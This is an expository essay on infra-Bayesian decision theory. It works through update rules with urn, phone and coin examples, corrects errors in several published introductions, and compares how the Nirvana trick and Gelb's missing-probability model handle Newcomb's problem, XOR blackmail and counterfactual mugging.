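In both columns, the agent ends up behaving like a Bayesian with one exact probability for red. This is a coincidence of the example, in which black is equally common in both urns. If the second urn's proportions were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, bets on red and black would be worth 0.25 and 0.5 without the ticket, and 0.625 and 0.25 with it. Neither pair adds up to 1, so some Knightian uncertainty would remain after the update.

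### What the normaliser is for

With one hypothesis, the last two steps don't change the ranking of bets, because they subtract the same number from every value and divide every value by another. When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's normaliser, just as Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales the weights to total 1.

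Suppose the agent had given the original pair of urns a weight of 1/2, and the other 1/2 to an urn with known proportions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The known urn has a normaliser of 0.5 whatever g is. Without the ticket, the pair's new weight is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. With the ticket, it is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The same evidence therefore lowers the pair's weight if the agent doesn't hold the ticket and raises it if the agent does.

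Kosoy and Appel therefore warn that the normaliser resembles a probability only when g is 0. In general, it measures how much the agent still has at stake after the observation. If no action could improve the agent's worst case under a hypothesis, the normaliser is 0 and the hypothesis drops out, much as the meteor did in the slot-machine example.

The same method was used to answer a reader who got stuck applying the rule to Parfit's hitchhiker. The reader thought that an agent already in town must treat the world in which it refuses to pay as logically impossible. The answer assumed that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, and assigned utilities of 0.4 to surviving and paying, 0.5 to surviving without paying, and 0 to dying in the desert. When the agent updates on being alive, it reduces each policy's measure but doesn't rescale it to 1. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and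 refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the agent pays. If it had rescaled the two policies separately, it would have compared 0.4 with 0.5 and refused.

### A phone lost in the dark

In *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, Jan Kirchner wanted to explain updating with an example like the urn, using pictures and school mathematics. Someone comes home late, can't turn on the light, and is looking for a phone. A bell curve represents their vague idea of where the phone is. A red blink gives some evidence, and the curve moves towards it. Kirchner then supposes that the searcher has two bell curves, one for each end of the room, with no probabilities for choosing between them, and that the blink comes from the right.

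For g = 0, Kirchner finds that the rule is more or less Bayes' theorem applied to each curve, with a shared denominator. This is correct, except that Kirchner writes "unlikely" where it should say "likely", since the update scales the curves by how likely they made the evidence. Kirchner also correctly notes that a proper infradistribution would contain every mixture of the two curves, but that the two curves alone determine every result in this example.

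The essay is wrong about the case g = 1. Kirchner describes g as how much the searcher cares about places that the evidence has made unlikely, and sets it to 1 because a mistake would be terrible (someone else may be asleep in the room). The curve on the left, which had predicted the blink badly, then rises sharply. Kirchner concludes that the searcher follows the light but never gives up the alternative, and starts over at the first sign of trouble. The essay's summary calls such updates "extremely sensitive to outliers".

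But g is a payoff, so setting it to 1 means that the searcher would have had the best possible result if the light had not blinked there, and setting it to 0 means the worst. Neither value amounts to not caring. The danger of waking someone belongs in the payoffs of the actions still available. The left-hand curve rises sharply because Kirchner draws b as though it were spread over the room like probability. A large b makes that a-measure less attractive to Murphy, who wants the lowest total.

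For example, suppose one distribution puts the phone on the left with probability 0.9 and the other puts it on the right with probability 0.9. The probability of a blink is 0.8 if the phone is on the right and 0.1 if it is on the left. The searcher can look on the right, look on the left, or stay in bed. Finding the phone is worth 1, looking in the wrong place is worth 0, and staying in bed is worth 0.6.

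| | Left-hand distribution | Right-hand distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on left after the blink | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Mass on right after the blink | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| b if g = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b if g = 1 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

In Kirchner's own example, g = 1 makes the searcher bolder than g = 0 does. For g = 0, looking on the right is worth 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47, so the searcher stays in bed. For g = 1, it is worth (0.91 − 0.27)/0.73, or about 0.88, so the searcher gets up and follows the light.

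The searcher also responds moderately to a second clue. Suppose another faint signal comes, with probability 0.3 if the phone is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. For g = 1, the value of looking on the right falls from 0.88 to 0.82. For a Bayesian who began with even odds, it would fall from 0.89 to 0.84.

A footnote in the version Kirchner posted on LessWrong makes a related mistake by saying that the normalisers for g = 0 and g = 1 are equal. For g = 0, the normaliser is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives the evidence. For g = 1, it is 1 minus the lowest probability of the evidence *not* occurring, which is the highest probability that any distribution gives the evidence. These are 0.3 and 0.8 in the urn example, and 0.17 and 0.73 in the phone example. They are equal only when every distribution in the set gives the evidence the same probability.

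Kirchner says that the normaliser makes no difference because both curves share it. That is true for one set but not for a prior over several sets, and the claim also obscures the one kind of case I can find where Kirchner's moral holds. Suppose the searcher gives weight 0.9 to a precise hypothesis, under which the blink had probability 1/4 and the phone is now on the right with probability 0.8. The searcher gives the other 0.1 to the hypothesis that anything could happen, with both the light and the phone.

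For g = 0, "anything could happen" has a normaliser of 0, because the blink might have been impossible, so it drops out. Looking on the right is then worth 0.8, and the searcher gets up. For g = 1, its normaliser is 1, because the blink might have been certain. Its weight rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.225), or about 0.31, and looking on the right is worth only about 0.55, so the searcher stays in bed. Here g = 1 does bring extra caution, because a vague hypothesis is not penalised for failing to predict the evidence. Kirchner gives a different reason, and someone who believed the footnote would calculate that the vague hypothesis drops out in both cases.

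Readers had trouble with the essay for simpler reasons. One was more confused after reading it, couldn't tell what kind of object each symbol stood for, and didn't see how g related to anything else. This reader wanted the essay to be either less formal or more formal. Kirchner agreed that the essay didn't make these things clear and explained that it replaces a general space of outcomes with an interval on a line. Kirchner also admitted to being too "hand-wavy" for fear of having to introduce a lot of measure theory. A later reader reported that many of the formula images had disappeared.

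The version on Kirchner's own site has the same moral but adds a short list matching the technical terms to everyday ones, which breaks off at the question of what g is. Kirchner admits to not having understood even the first part of Kosoy and Appel's argument for caring about g after two readings, and to doubting whether it is ever reasonable to refuse to give a best guess.

### Demski's forgotten reasons

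Abram Demski's explanation, in the comments under the 2022 job advertisement, is a few paragraphs long and has no formulas. Demski writes that people who use sets of probabilities reason by the worst case but have no good way to update. They can't simply update every distribution in the set, "because [reasons i am forgetting]". Demski describes an infradistribution as, for most purposes, a generalized set of distributions that does have a good update rule.

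Demski gives the most useful answer in any of the introductions for a newcomer who asks what an infradistribution is, because he explains what the extra machinery is for before describing it. Demski also mentions the learning guarantees, which require only a hypothesis that includes the truth and not too much else.

Kosoy supplied the missing reason, that an agent updating every distribution may act differently from one that plans ahead. Demski's account also overstates what was missing from the older literature, since Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Demski and Kirchner had both worked through the original posts, yet neither could reproduce the argument for the new rule. The coin example is sound, but Diffractor and Kosoy give it in prose, without a table of the four policies, and move quickly to negative measures.

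### Exercises at school level

Practice would probably help more than another explanation. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2023) set out to provide it in *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, with simple exercises and answers at the back, at a level close to a high-school probability class. The original posts assume something like a mathematics degree, so an introduction at this level is needed. However, the author called it "80%-baked" and posted it with an unfinished answer sheet and a warning about possible mistakes. Nobody has commented on the post, so there is no public list of errors.

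Someone without reliable answers to compare against can still check an update in three ways. After the last step, a bet that always pays 0 must be worth 0, and one that always pays 1 must be worth 1. If the set contains only one distribution, the result must agree with Bayes' rule. The ranking of actions must match the ranking of the complete plans that contain them, as it does in the coin example. This third check takes the most work, and it is the one that separate conditioning fails.

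### Introductions with no update rule

Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* describes how a Bayesian updates but not how an infra-Bayesian does. Larsen mentions the value of histories ruled out by an observation only in a reply to a comment, which refers to a term that "tracks off branch expected utility". The post defines an infradistribution as a convex set of probability distributions. By that definition, an agent's beliefs would usually stop being an infradistribution after its first observation. A reader who knows only this post will naturally assume that the agent updates by conditioning each distribution, and nothing in the post warns against this.

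Gelb's outline of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* lists no update rule for any of the five parts. The omission does less harm there because Gelb always compares whole policies, which already include the agent's response to every observation. The decision processes in the fourth part don't need off-history value. Murphy can choose a new probability of extinction for the tigers each year, so the conservation group can work backwards from the last year and ignore the branches that didn't happen.

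A reader of Gelb who tries to update without help may delete the outcomes that an observation has ruled out, because this seems neutral. In the notation of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, missing mass contributes no loss, so deleting those outcomes amounts to setting g to 1. If the agent without a ticket at the three-coloured urn deleted the green balls, it would find a worst-case loss of 0.2 for a bet on red and 0.6 for a bet on black, and would bet on red as though it held the ticket. To get the right answer, it has to keep the loss of 1 that it would have suffered on green. The worst-case losses are then 0.9 for red and 0.8 for black, so it bets on black.

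## How do small worked examples explain Newcomb's problem and its variants?

Larsen's *Distillation* uses small payoff tables to explain the Nirvana trick, an older way to model predictors. The fifth part of Gelb's sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, replaces the trick with missing probability mass and works through six problems. The two methods agree on Newcomb's problem and fail on the same variant of it, but they differ when a predictor occasionally makes mistakes.

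### Two predictions and an infinite reward

In Larsen's version of Newcomb's problem, box A is transparent and holds $1, and box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, Omega, a predictor that is never wrong, put $100 in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise.

If the agent simply treats the prediction as unknown, the worst-case rule gives the wrong answer:

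| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $101 | $1 | $1 |

The agent would take both boxes and get $1. But the $0 and the $101 can occur only if Omega is wrong. The Nirvana trick replaces both with an infinite reward:

| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
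|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $100 | ∞ | $100 |
| Two-box | ∞ | $1 | $1 |

Murphy picks the column after seeing the policy and wants the agent to do badly, so Murphy never picks an infinite entry. This leaves only the correct prediction in each row, so the agent compares $100 with $1 and takes box B alone. The infinite reward serves only to stop Murphy from choosing an incorrect prediction.

The trick works only if Murphy has a correct prediction to pick for every policy. If the agent's set left out the environment in which Omega predicts two-boxing, two-boxing would be worth ∞, and the agent would two-box for a reward that doesn't exist. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the two technical posts that followed the original introduction, rules this out with its first condition on hypotheses, which requires Murphy to have an option that avoids Nirvana whatever the agent's policy.

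### When the agent can see into both boxes

In the transparent version, the agent can see whether box B is full before choosing. Omega puts $100 in box B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. A policy now consists of two numbers, how many boxes the agent takes if B is empty and how many it takes if B is full. Under the policy "2, 1", the agent takes both boxes if B is empty and B alone if it is full.

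The agent has four possible policies, and Omega has four possible predictions. Omega fills the box when the second number of its prediction is 1, and the agent gets a payoff of ∞ if its action contradicts the prediction.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicts 1, 1 | Omega predicts 1, 2 | Omega predicts 2, 1 | Omega predicts 2, 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | $100 | $0 | $100 | ∞ | $0 |
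| 1, 2 | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | ∞ | $0 |
| 2, 1 | $100 | ∞ | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| 2, 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | $1 |

An agent with the policy "2, 1" takes both boxes if box B is empty and only box B if it is full, so it should get $100. But Murphy can make Omega predict "2, 2", which is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box. Box B is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as Omega predicted. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction.

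Under this rule, "2, 1" and "2, 2" are therefore both worth $1, and two-boxing in front of a full box counts as optimal. Against the real Omega, "2, 1" earns $100 and "2, 2" earns $1.

Larsen explains the failure correctly but, when comparing results, wrongly says that the policies "1, 1" and "1, 2" would guarantee $100. The policies that earn $100 are "1, 1" and "2, 1". The mistake may come from *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which puts the action for a full box first.

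According to a helpful rule of thumb in the same technical post, perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent has to make a good situation worse for that situation to arise at all, as when it gives up $1 in front of a full box. Making a bad situation worse so that it never arises doesn't cause this trouble. Refusing to pay blackmailers is an example, since a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment will send a demand and get a refusal.

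### What a 1% error rate changes

Suppose that Omega does the opposite of what it intended 1% of the time. Murphy can still pick the prediction "2, 2" against an agent whose policy is "2, 1". The box is then empty with probability 0.99 and full with probability 0.01. If it is full, the agent takes B alone, which contradicts the prediction and gives infinite reward. The agent's expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × ∞, which is infinite, so Murphy avoids this prediction.

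The same happens with every false prediction. Any two policies differ on an empty box, a full box or both, and the agent may now see either. Only the correct predictions have finite values:

- 1, 1: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = $99
- 1, 2: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 101 = $1.01
- 2, 1: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01
- 2, 2: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = $2

The agent picks "2, 1", even if it will play only once. Larsen assumes that Omega's error rate is at most 1%, but the agent's choice stays the same until the error rate reaches about 49.7%, where the two best policies have equal values.

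Readers might find it odd that a worse predictor gives a better result, but the agent's hypothesis only has to allow for an error. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* goes further by letting the chance of error be infinitely small. In this repair, a hypothesis labels each way of reaching Nirvana as possible or impossible, and one with probability zero can still count as possible. The post calls a measure with such labels a surmeasure. If the hypothesis marks a full box as possible when Omega has predicted "2, 2", Murphy avoids that prediction, and the agent with the policy "2, 1" can count on its $100.

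### What Larsen's tables leave out

The tables are the easiest way into this part of the theory, and a reader can check every entry. They simplify three things.

Larsen uses "infradistribution" for any convex set of probability distributions, which doesn't make the tables wrong. A set containing the two environments of Newcomb's problem should also contain their mixtures. But any mixture gives some chance of a false prediction and so has infinite value, which means that Murphy, who minimizes value, ignores it.

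The infinite reward is a bigger departure, because utilities in the theory normally lie between 0 and 1. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* does use an infinite reward, defining Nirvana as a special observation that ends the history, but it needs several awkward exceptions. It forbids negative measure on Nirvana, which would be worth −∞. An update must also discard any Nirvana in the branches that didn't happen, because the off-history value would otherwise be infinite. The post describes an alternative, in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward of 1 forever, as cleaner but too weak to prevent every false prediction.

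The trick also works only if policies are deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin might contradict either prediction, and the coin toss would then look better than one-boxing. Larsen assumes that an agent is a fixed function from observations to actions, but doesn't show what would go wrong without this assumption.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

Philosophers mostly discuss Newcomb's problem as a dispute between two theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. One-boxing is good evidence that box B is full, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. Choosing can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends two-boxing.

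A reader of Larsen's post thought the Nirvana trick was evidential decision theory under another name. An evidential agent that gave no credence to worlds where Omega is wrong would also compare $100 with $1. The reader asked how infra-Bayesianism was different.

Larsen agreed that evidential and infra-Bayesian agents match exactly in Newcomb's problem, but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands on one side, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands on the other, the predictor pays the agent, but only if the agent would have paid the $100. An evidential agent that has seen the coin land on the losing side compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent still considers the case in which it would have won, so it pays.

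This answers the question, but it shows that the difference comes from evaluating whole policies in advance. An evidential agent that chose its policy before the coin toss would pay too. Larsen's tables can't show this, because in the opaque problem the agent observes nothing before choosing.

Rohin Shah, discussing a summary of the theory with Kosoy and Appel, noticed that the trick doesn't depend on pessimism either. Suppose the agent assumes the best case instead of the worst, and a contradiction gives it a payoff of −∞. One-boxing is then worth the larger of $100 and −∞, and two-boxing the larger of −∞ and $1, so the agent still one-boxes. Kosoy confirmed this. In Newcomb's problem, assuming the worst case only selects the true prediction. Infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case rather than the best because it gives the agent a guarantee in the parts of the world the agent can't predict.

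Another critic objected that a designer has to add the infinite reward by hand, so the trick only returns what was put into it and doesn't explain how to reason about actions one won't take. Earlier work by Appel partly answers this. If a hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent's behaviour, the agent can find out what a policy leads to by updating on the fact that it follows that policy. Appel found that the most obvious way of doing this automatically produces a state of maximum utility. The trick therefore need not be arbitrary, but the transparent problem shows that it still doesn't work everywhere.

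### Missing probability instead of infinite reward

Gelb's version replaces the infinite reward with supracontributions. A supracontribution is a set of measures that Gelb calls contributions, and the mass missing from a contribution represents a logical contradiction. The expected loss under a supracontribution is the highest expected loss under any of its contributions.

Gelb suggests thinking of a supracontribution as a "fuzzy" set, to which a probability distribution can belong by degrees, whereas a distribution is either in an ordinary credal set or not. The degree is the largest fraction by which the distribution can be multiplied and still be in the set. For example, one such set contains all contributions with at most 0.6 on black and at most 0.2 on red. The distribution with 0.75 on black and 0.25 on red belongs to it to degree 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.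 A fair coin belongs to degree 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the limit on red.

The model of a predictor is a fuzzy supra-POMDP. It has a set of states, a supracontribution over starting states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. It also has a transition rule, which takes a state and an action and returns a supracontribution over the next state. Each supracontribution is a set, and Murphy picks one member of it.

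For a problem with a predictor, the state records which policy Omega has predicted and what the agent has observed so far. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. Murphy picks the predicted policy, without any restriction.
2. If the agent's action fits the prediction, the problem's own probabilities determine the next observation.
3. If the action contradicts the prediction, the transition rule returns only the zero measure, so all the probability on that branch vanishes.
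4. At the end of the episode, Murphy picks a prediction for the next one.

In Gelb's version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Getting $1,000,000 has a loss of 0 and getting $1,000 has a loss of 1. If Murphy predicts correctly, one-boxing has a loss of 0 and two-boxing a loss of 1. If Murphy predicts wrongly, everything vanishes and the loss is 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. The calculation no longer uses infinite quantities.

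A coin toss between the two actions is also no longer attractive. Its worst-case loss would be 0.5, because half the probability would remain if Murphy predicted two-boxing.

*Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, an openly speculative blog post, looks for a deeper reason why missing probability helps. In ordinary probability theory, running a process and discarding its output is equivalent to never running it, because the output probabilities add up to 1. The post suggests that puzzles like Newcomb's depend on this equivalence failing. It does fail in Gelb's model. If Omega has predicted one-boxing and the agent takes both boxes, the total probability drops from 1 to 0 even if nobody looks at the money. But this restates how the model works without explaining why it should lead to good decisions. The post itself notes that other theories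 also let probabilities add up to less than 1.

### Blackmail and counterfactual mugging

In Gelb's next example, XOR blackmail, a contradiction removes part of the probability, rather than all or none of it as in Newcomb's problem. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, has a letter saying that either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is true.

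An agent that always pays therefore gets the letter when there are no termites, and one that never pays gets it when there are termites. An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that the house is sound, while a causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on the termites.

Gelb sets the loss at 1 for losing $1,000,000, 0.001 for losing $1,000 and 0 for losing nothing. If the prediction is correct, the losses are:

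- Pay: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099
- Refuse: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Murphy can also predict wrongly. Suppose the agent pays and Murphy predicts refusal. With probability 0.99 there are no termites, so no letter comes and the agent loses nothing. With probability 0.01 there are termites and the letter comes, but the agent pays. This contradicts the prediction, so the 0.01 is dropped and adds nothing to the loss. The total loss is 0, which is less than Murphy can cause by predicting correctly.

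If the agent refuses and Murphy predicts payment, the letter comes with probability 0.99, but the agent's refusal removes that probability. In the remaining 0.01, the house has termites and no letter comes, so the loss is 0.01. The agent's worst-case loss is therefore 0.01 if it refuses and 0.01099 if it pays. Refusing saves $990 on average.

Both usual theories go wrong by this standard in counterfactual mugging. In Gelb's version, the agent must decide whether to pay $100 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets $10,000 only if a predictor expects it to pay on heads. The loss is 1 for losing $100, 0 for gaining $10,000 and about 0.990 for ending with no change.

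| Problem | Policy | Loss if Murphy predicts correctly | Loss if Murphy predicts wrongly | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb | two-box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

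The 0.495 for the agent that pays comes from the tails branch, where the predictor wrongly withholds the $10,000. The heads branch contributes nothing because the agent pays when it was predicted not to. Paying is better by a wide margin, but Murphy comes close to preferring the false prediction.

If the coin landed heads only 1% of the time, Murphy would prefer a false prediction, which would leave 99% of the probability in place. The agent that pays would then have a worst-case loss of about 0.980 in a single round, compared with only 0.01 if the prediction were correct. It would still choose to pay, since refusing would give a loss of 0.990, but its guaranteed result would be far worse than what it would really get.

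### Pseudocausality and the theorem that uses it

Gelb applies the model to two transparent versions of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In one of them, as in Larsen's version, Omega fills box B only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. The model fails here in the same way as Larsen's table, because the policies "2, 1" and "2, 2" both have a worst-case loss of 0.999, the loss for ending up with $1,000. Gelb adds that an agent could learn this model with low regret and still take both boxes whenever box B is full, because it would learn to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

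In the other version, Omega leaves box B empty only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is "1, 2", which takes B alone if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega fills B for an agent with this policy, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The model still yields this policy when the boxes are transparent and Omega predicts perfectly. If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes and leaves B empty, the agent takes B alone, which contradicts the prediction.

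The two versions differ in whether they are pseudocausal. A history fits a policy if the policy would have taken the same action at every point in that history. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy P such that every other policy whose possible histories all fit P is also optimal.

The version that depends on a full box fails this condition. If an agent always takes both boxes, the only possible history is that box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes and gains $1,000. This history fits the optimal policy "2, 1", which also takes both when B is empty, but always taking both is not optimal. The condition also fails for the other optimal policy, "1, 1". An agent following "1, 2" can only find B empty, take it alone and earn nothing. That history fits "1, 1", but "1, 2" is not optimal.

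Gelb's definition is less strict than a common summary of the condition, which says that a problem must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In the version that depends on an empty box, the agent that gets $1,001,000 never sees an empty box, yet its reward depends on what it would do with one.

The summary is closer to the condition in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which ignores payoffs. This condition says that if everything that might happen under one policy also fits another, the hypothesis must allow it under the other policy too. Always taking B alone leads to a full box, and this history fits "2, 1". But Omega would give an agent with the policy "2, 1" an empty box, so the stricter condition fails. Gelb's condition holds because the option of a full box doesn't help Murphy, who would rather give that agent $1,000 than $1,000,000.

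Gelb's theorem concerns an agent that repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem. As the agent becomes more patient, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the lowest expected loss in the real problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit also becomes optimal for the real problem.

In the proof, Murphy can always predict correctly, so the worst-case loss is never below the loss in the real problem. Murphy can raise it only by predicting wrongly, but pseudocausality ensures that any wrong prediction that hurts the agent more than a correct one also removes some fixed share of the remaining probability. After enough of these predictions, so little probability remains that further losses add almost nothing to the expected loss. Murphy can therefore gain from wrong predictions in only a few episodes, which matter little to a patient agent.

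The failure in the transparent problem comes from this way of modelling predictors, in which Murphy picks a prediction and contradictions remove it. Laws in general don't have this limit. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that writing down directly what happens under each policy can give a law with the same best policies, even if the predictor is perfect, as long as changes to the policy in the far future have little effect now. This condition allows an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever. The resulting hypothesis no longer comes from a set of ordinary environments.

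### Why Gelb's agent has to play more than once

In Gelb's last example, Omega is no longer a perfect predictor. If Omega expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing B full, it still fills B with some small probability. If it expects the agent to take only B, it always fills B. In Larsen's model, any such chance of error is enough to make the agent one-box in a single round, but in Gelb's model it isn't.

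Suppose the error rate is 0.01. Losses range from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for nothing, with about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 0.999 for $1,000. Murphy predicts that the agent would take both boxes if box B were full. With probability 0.99, B is empty, and the agent takes both boxes under either policy, "2, 1" or "2, 2", for a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.01, B is full. Under "2, 2", the agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, for a loss of 0. Under "2, 1", the agent takes only B, which contradicts the prediction and also has a loss of 0. Both policies have a worst-case loss of 0.989.

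The tie arises because Gelb's contradiction is worth as much as the best ordinary outcome. In Larsen's noisy table, a contradiction worth $101, the most the agent could ordinarily win, would produce the same tie at $2. Any larger reward would break the tie in favour of "2, 1", so the agent can choose correctly without an infinite reward. The reward would have to be at least $9,802 for Murphy to give up the false prediction and the agent to be guaranteed its full $99.01. Neither of these larger rewards is possible in a theory that keeps all utilities between 0 and 1.

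Repetition breaks the tie because a contradiction in any episode removes the whole history, including the losses in every other episode. The agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts Murphy's prediction, so its worst-case loss stays at 0.989 per episode. The agent with the policy "2, 1" has a new chance of having its history removed each time Murphy predicts wrongly.

Gelb gives the loss for the case in which Murphy is wrong every time, and the limit when Murphy is right in most episodes. The figures below do not appear in Gelb's post. They come from letting Murphy predict wrongly in any number of episodes, k out of n. The probability that survives is 0.99 to the power k, so the average loss per episode is

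0.99^k × [0.999 × k + 0.001 × (n − k)] ÷ n

and Murphy picks the k that makes this as large as possible.

| Episodes | Wrong predictions that hurt "2, 1" most | Worst-case average loss of "2, 1" | Worst-case average loss of "2, 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |

The better policy is ahead from the second episode, but only slightly. Over 1,000 episodes, Murphy does best by predicting wrongly about 98 times. The two cases Gelb describes suggest faster progress, with an average loss of only 0.00004 if Murphy is wrong in all 1,000 episodes and 0.001 if Murphy is always right. Gelb correctly concludes that "2, 1" wins in the long run, but the policy's guaranteed loss reaches 0.001, the loss in the real problem, only after about 99,000 episodes, when Murphy no longer gains from even one wrong prediction.

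With a smaller error rate, the agent needs proportionally more episodes. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* anticipated this problem. It set aside the version of Nirvana worth 1 forever because that version is too weak if the agent could expose a false prediction only in a very unlikely situation or in the far future.

Larsen's method works for an agent that meets Omega once, but it requires infinite utilities, which require awkward exceptions. Gelb's method fits the rest of the theory, including its definitions of regret and learning, but in noisy problems it gives useful guarantees only to an agent that expects many rounds.

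### The comparison with other decision theories

Gelb summarizes the six problems in a table showing where each decision theory recommends the best policy. Causal decision theory fails on Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory fails on XOR blackmail, and both fail on counterfactual mugging. Infra-Bayesian decision theory succeeds on all three, and on the transparent problem where the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. It succeeds in the limit on the noisy problem, and fails only on the transparent problem where a perfect predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Evidential decision theory sometimes has no answer for the transparent problems, because it would have to condition on an event with probability zero.

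The individual results are right, but the comparison favours theories that choose whole policies. Gelb defines the optimal policy as the one with the lowest expected loss when Omega's prediction matches it. A causal decision theorist would reject that standard and say that an agent in front of the boxes should take both, even if people inclined to do so end up poorer. By Gelb's standard, a Bayesian agent that knew the problem and compared policies beforehand would get all six right, including the one on which infra-Bayesianism fails.

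The supra-POMDP makes it possible to treat predictors as part of an ordinary learning problem. Its transitions depend only on the current state and the agent's action, so the model doesn't have to take the agent's policy as an input. An agent that has this model among its hypotheses, and achieves low regret on it, must come to one-box in the repeated Newcomb's problem. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its own list of solved problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. Gelb's repeated problems partly address this, though the agent still needs a suitable model in its prior.

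Gelb also describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. Functional decision theory gives the right answer to all six problems. Gelb claims that the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage of being precise enough to run as code in a learning agent.

The program by Aryal and colleagues supports only part of that claim. Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing is worth 10a and two-boxing is worth 11 − 10a, so one-boxing is better when a is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice both above and below 0.55. But they gave it the whole table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also let its model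 depend directly on its policy, with one expected value for each policy, so the program used neither Murphy nor the Nirvana trick. An ordinary expected-value calculation over policies gives the same answer.

This direct approach allows randomized policies, unlike the infinite-reward trick. Aryal and colleagues report that it also finds the best policy in games where the agent has to randomize, such as some versions of Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts where the agent will flee.

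### An older theory of weighted probabilities

A reader of Gelb's post pointed out that contributions resemble the weighted probabilities that Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung had studied. A contribution with 0.6 on black and 0.2 on red corresponds to a distribution with 0.75 on black and 0.25 on red, given weight 0.8. Halpern and Leung recommended minimizing the worst weighted regret, and the reader asked whether this was the same as minimizing loss over a supracontribution.

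The reply was that the two theories share the weights but use different decision rules. Halpern and Leung compare each action with the best action in the same possible world, while infra-Bayesianism looks at the loss itself. Suppose the losses are as follows:

| Action | Loss in world 1 | Loss in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |

When both worlds have weight 1, the worst loss is 0.9 for X and 1 for Y, so an infra-Bayesian agent chooses X. The regret of X is 0 in world 1 and 0.4 in world 2, and the regret of Y is 0.1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. An agent that minimizes its worst regret therefore chooses Y. It would switch to X if the weight of world 2 fell below 0.25, because the weighted regret of X would fall below 0.1.

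The reply also argued that loss is preferable because regret measured against the best choice in each possible world works poorly for learning. In Markov decision processes with an adversary, an agent would need an impractical amount of data to keep this regret low. Even for slot machines, the usual results assume that the adversary doesn't react to what the agent does. Predictors and other agents do react, so that assumption would exclude many of the problems Gelb's model is for.
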